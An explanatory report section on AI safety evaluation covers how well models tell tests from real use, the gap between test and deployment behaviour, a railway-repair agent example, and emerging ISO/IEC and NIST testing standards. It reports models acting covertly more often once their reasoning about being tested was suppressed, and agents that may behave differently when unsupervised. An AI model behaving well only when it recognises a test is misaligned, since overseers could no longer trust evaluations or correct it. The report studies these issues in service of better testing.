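In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of hundreds of transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. These results show that models can make this distinction when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result.

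If they do behave differently, a larger test will not help. Suppose the railway agent breaks a safety rule in 50 of 1,000 test runs, or 5%, and the operator's limit is 10%. More runs would give a more precise figure for the test, but the rate in use could still be 25%. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, use these percentages in an example and define the gap as

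> gap = rate in tests − rate in use

which here is 5% − 25% = −20 percentage points. They also prove that an average score cannot reveal the gap. A model that always follows the rule in tests and never in use has the same average as one that follows it half the time in both.

Some claims remain valid despite such a gap. If the agent booked a repair in a test, that still shows it can do so. The claim that it breaks the rule 5% of the time becomes much weaker, and the claim that it stays below 10% in use must be withdrawn if there is evidence that the test suppresses violations by more than 5 percentage points. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that auditors replay the same tasks in a realistic setting, measure the gap and rewrite the claim accordingly. So far they have applied this method only to published incidents, without new measurements.

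In one of those incidents, OpenAI and Apollo Research had trained models to act covertly less often. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, the models acted covertly more often again. The training may have partly taught them to behave well when they recognize a test.

Safety tests may make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that tests can make models look safer. But in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six OpenAI models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its performance substantially, in one direction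 when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its models are safer in use than in tests, and outsiders would need its records of real use to check. Still, the result is a good reason not to correct every score in the same direction.

If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the developer's model mentions tests during evaluations and during real use, but acknowledges that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Making tests more realistic also has limits. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of the institute's own work with a coding agent for comparison with real use. It notes that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody gives to models yet, so a model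 could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the details.

Booking repairs is not one of those tasks. The operator could let the agent process every incoming note for two months while staff approve or reject each booking. Because the notes and the system would be real, the evidence would apply much more directly to actual use, although the agent might still behave differently once staff stop checking.

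### Standards in preparation

The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI is the main international project in this area. ISO/IEC published Part 2, an overview, as a technical specification in 2025, after a final vote from June to August (ISO/IEC, 2025). Part 2 adapts an established series on software testing and helps organisations plan tests according to risk. Other parts cover verification and validation, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

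Part 8 will deal with generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text. Singapore proposed it to make the results of benchmarks and red teaming easier to reproduce and compare, according to the online magazine SmartCitiesWorld. It is meant to include requirements as well as guidance, and to cover how to analyze and document results. The project began in September 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*. By June 2026, ISO had a working group's draft that had not yet reached the committee stage.

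Part 8 covers only systems that take text and produce text, so it would leave out questions with images, where models made most of their mistakes in Humanity's First Exam. Its scope does not mention agents. It builds on ISO/IEC 23282, which is also unfinished.

ISO/IEC TS 25568, which Portail Qualité listed as under development in July 2026, will give guidance on risks in generative AI systems. Because its title describes it as guidance, the finished document may contain few requirements or none. According to an earlier proposal that BIS circulated, probably the origin of this project, no standard defined who is responsible for which risks. This is a practical problem for the railway operator, which can restrict what its agent may book but cannot retrain the model.

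Besides its zero draft on documentation, NIST has outlined one on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Nobody can claim conformity to an outline.

### Is it too early for detailed standards?

One view is that committees should wait until researchers know how to measure these systems. Bisconti and Galisai support standards, but they point out that benchmarks often reward superficial patterns and that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. Tests also need to be precise enough for laboratories to get similar results but flexible enough to keep up with new techniques.

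Li and colleagues recently found two faults in earlier ways of measuring whether models recognise tests. Scores depended partly on which model had written the real-use transcripts, which could change how the models ranked. Questions that worked well for one model could also be almost useless for another. A standard based on the earlier method would have needed correcting soon after publication. A flawed test can also do harm while it is in use, because developers will train their models to pass it, and a standard cited under the AI Act would give the results legal weight.

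The opposing view is that developers will make claims whether or not a standard exists. They already publish scores, and without a standard each one chooses the measure, the settings and how to treat refusals. Bisconti and Galisai argue that every provider would then have to devise its own way to prove adequacy, and assessors would struggle to compare the results. The AI Act's deadlines are also fixed, regardless of whether the research has matured.

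There is a strong case for waiting to standardize particular benchmarks and pass marks. Nobody can yet justify a rule that every agent must score 90% on all 16 tries, and public questions lose value as developers train on them. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for this reason.

It is much weaker for rules on how to run and report a test. A standard could already require developers to state the model version and settings, the number of questions and repeats, the confidence interval, how refusals were treated, and any evidence that the system behaves the same way in use as in the test. Bisconti and Galisai suggest several rules of this kind, including a list of untested functions. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports explain how the evaluators checked for refusals and for shortcuts that earn credit without showing the ability being tested.

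Developers could still set a low threshold under such rules, so following them would not show that a system is good enough. But the rules would make it easier to spot when a developer has chosen a flattering measure. If a developer had to publish both the single-try score and the all-tries score, the railway operator would see the 91% and the 63% before letting an agent book repairs unsupervised.
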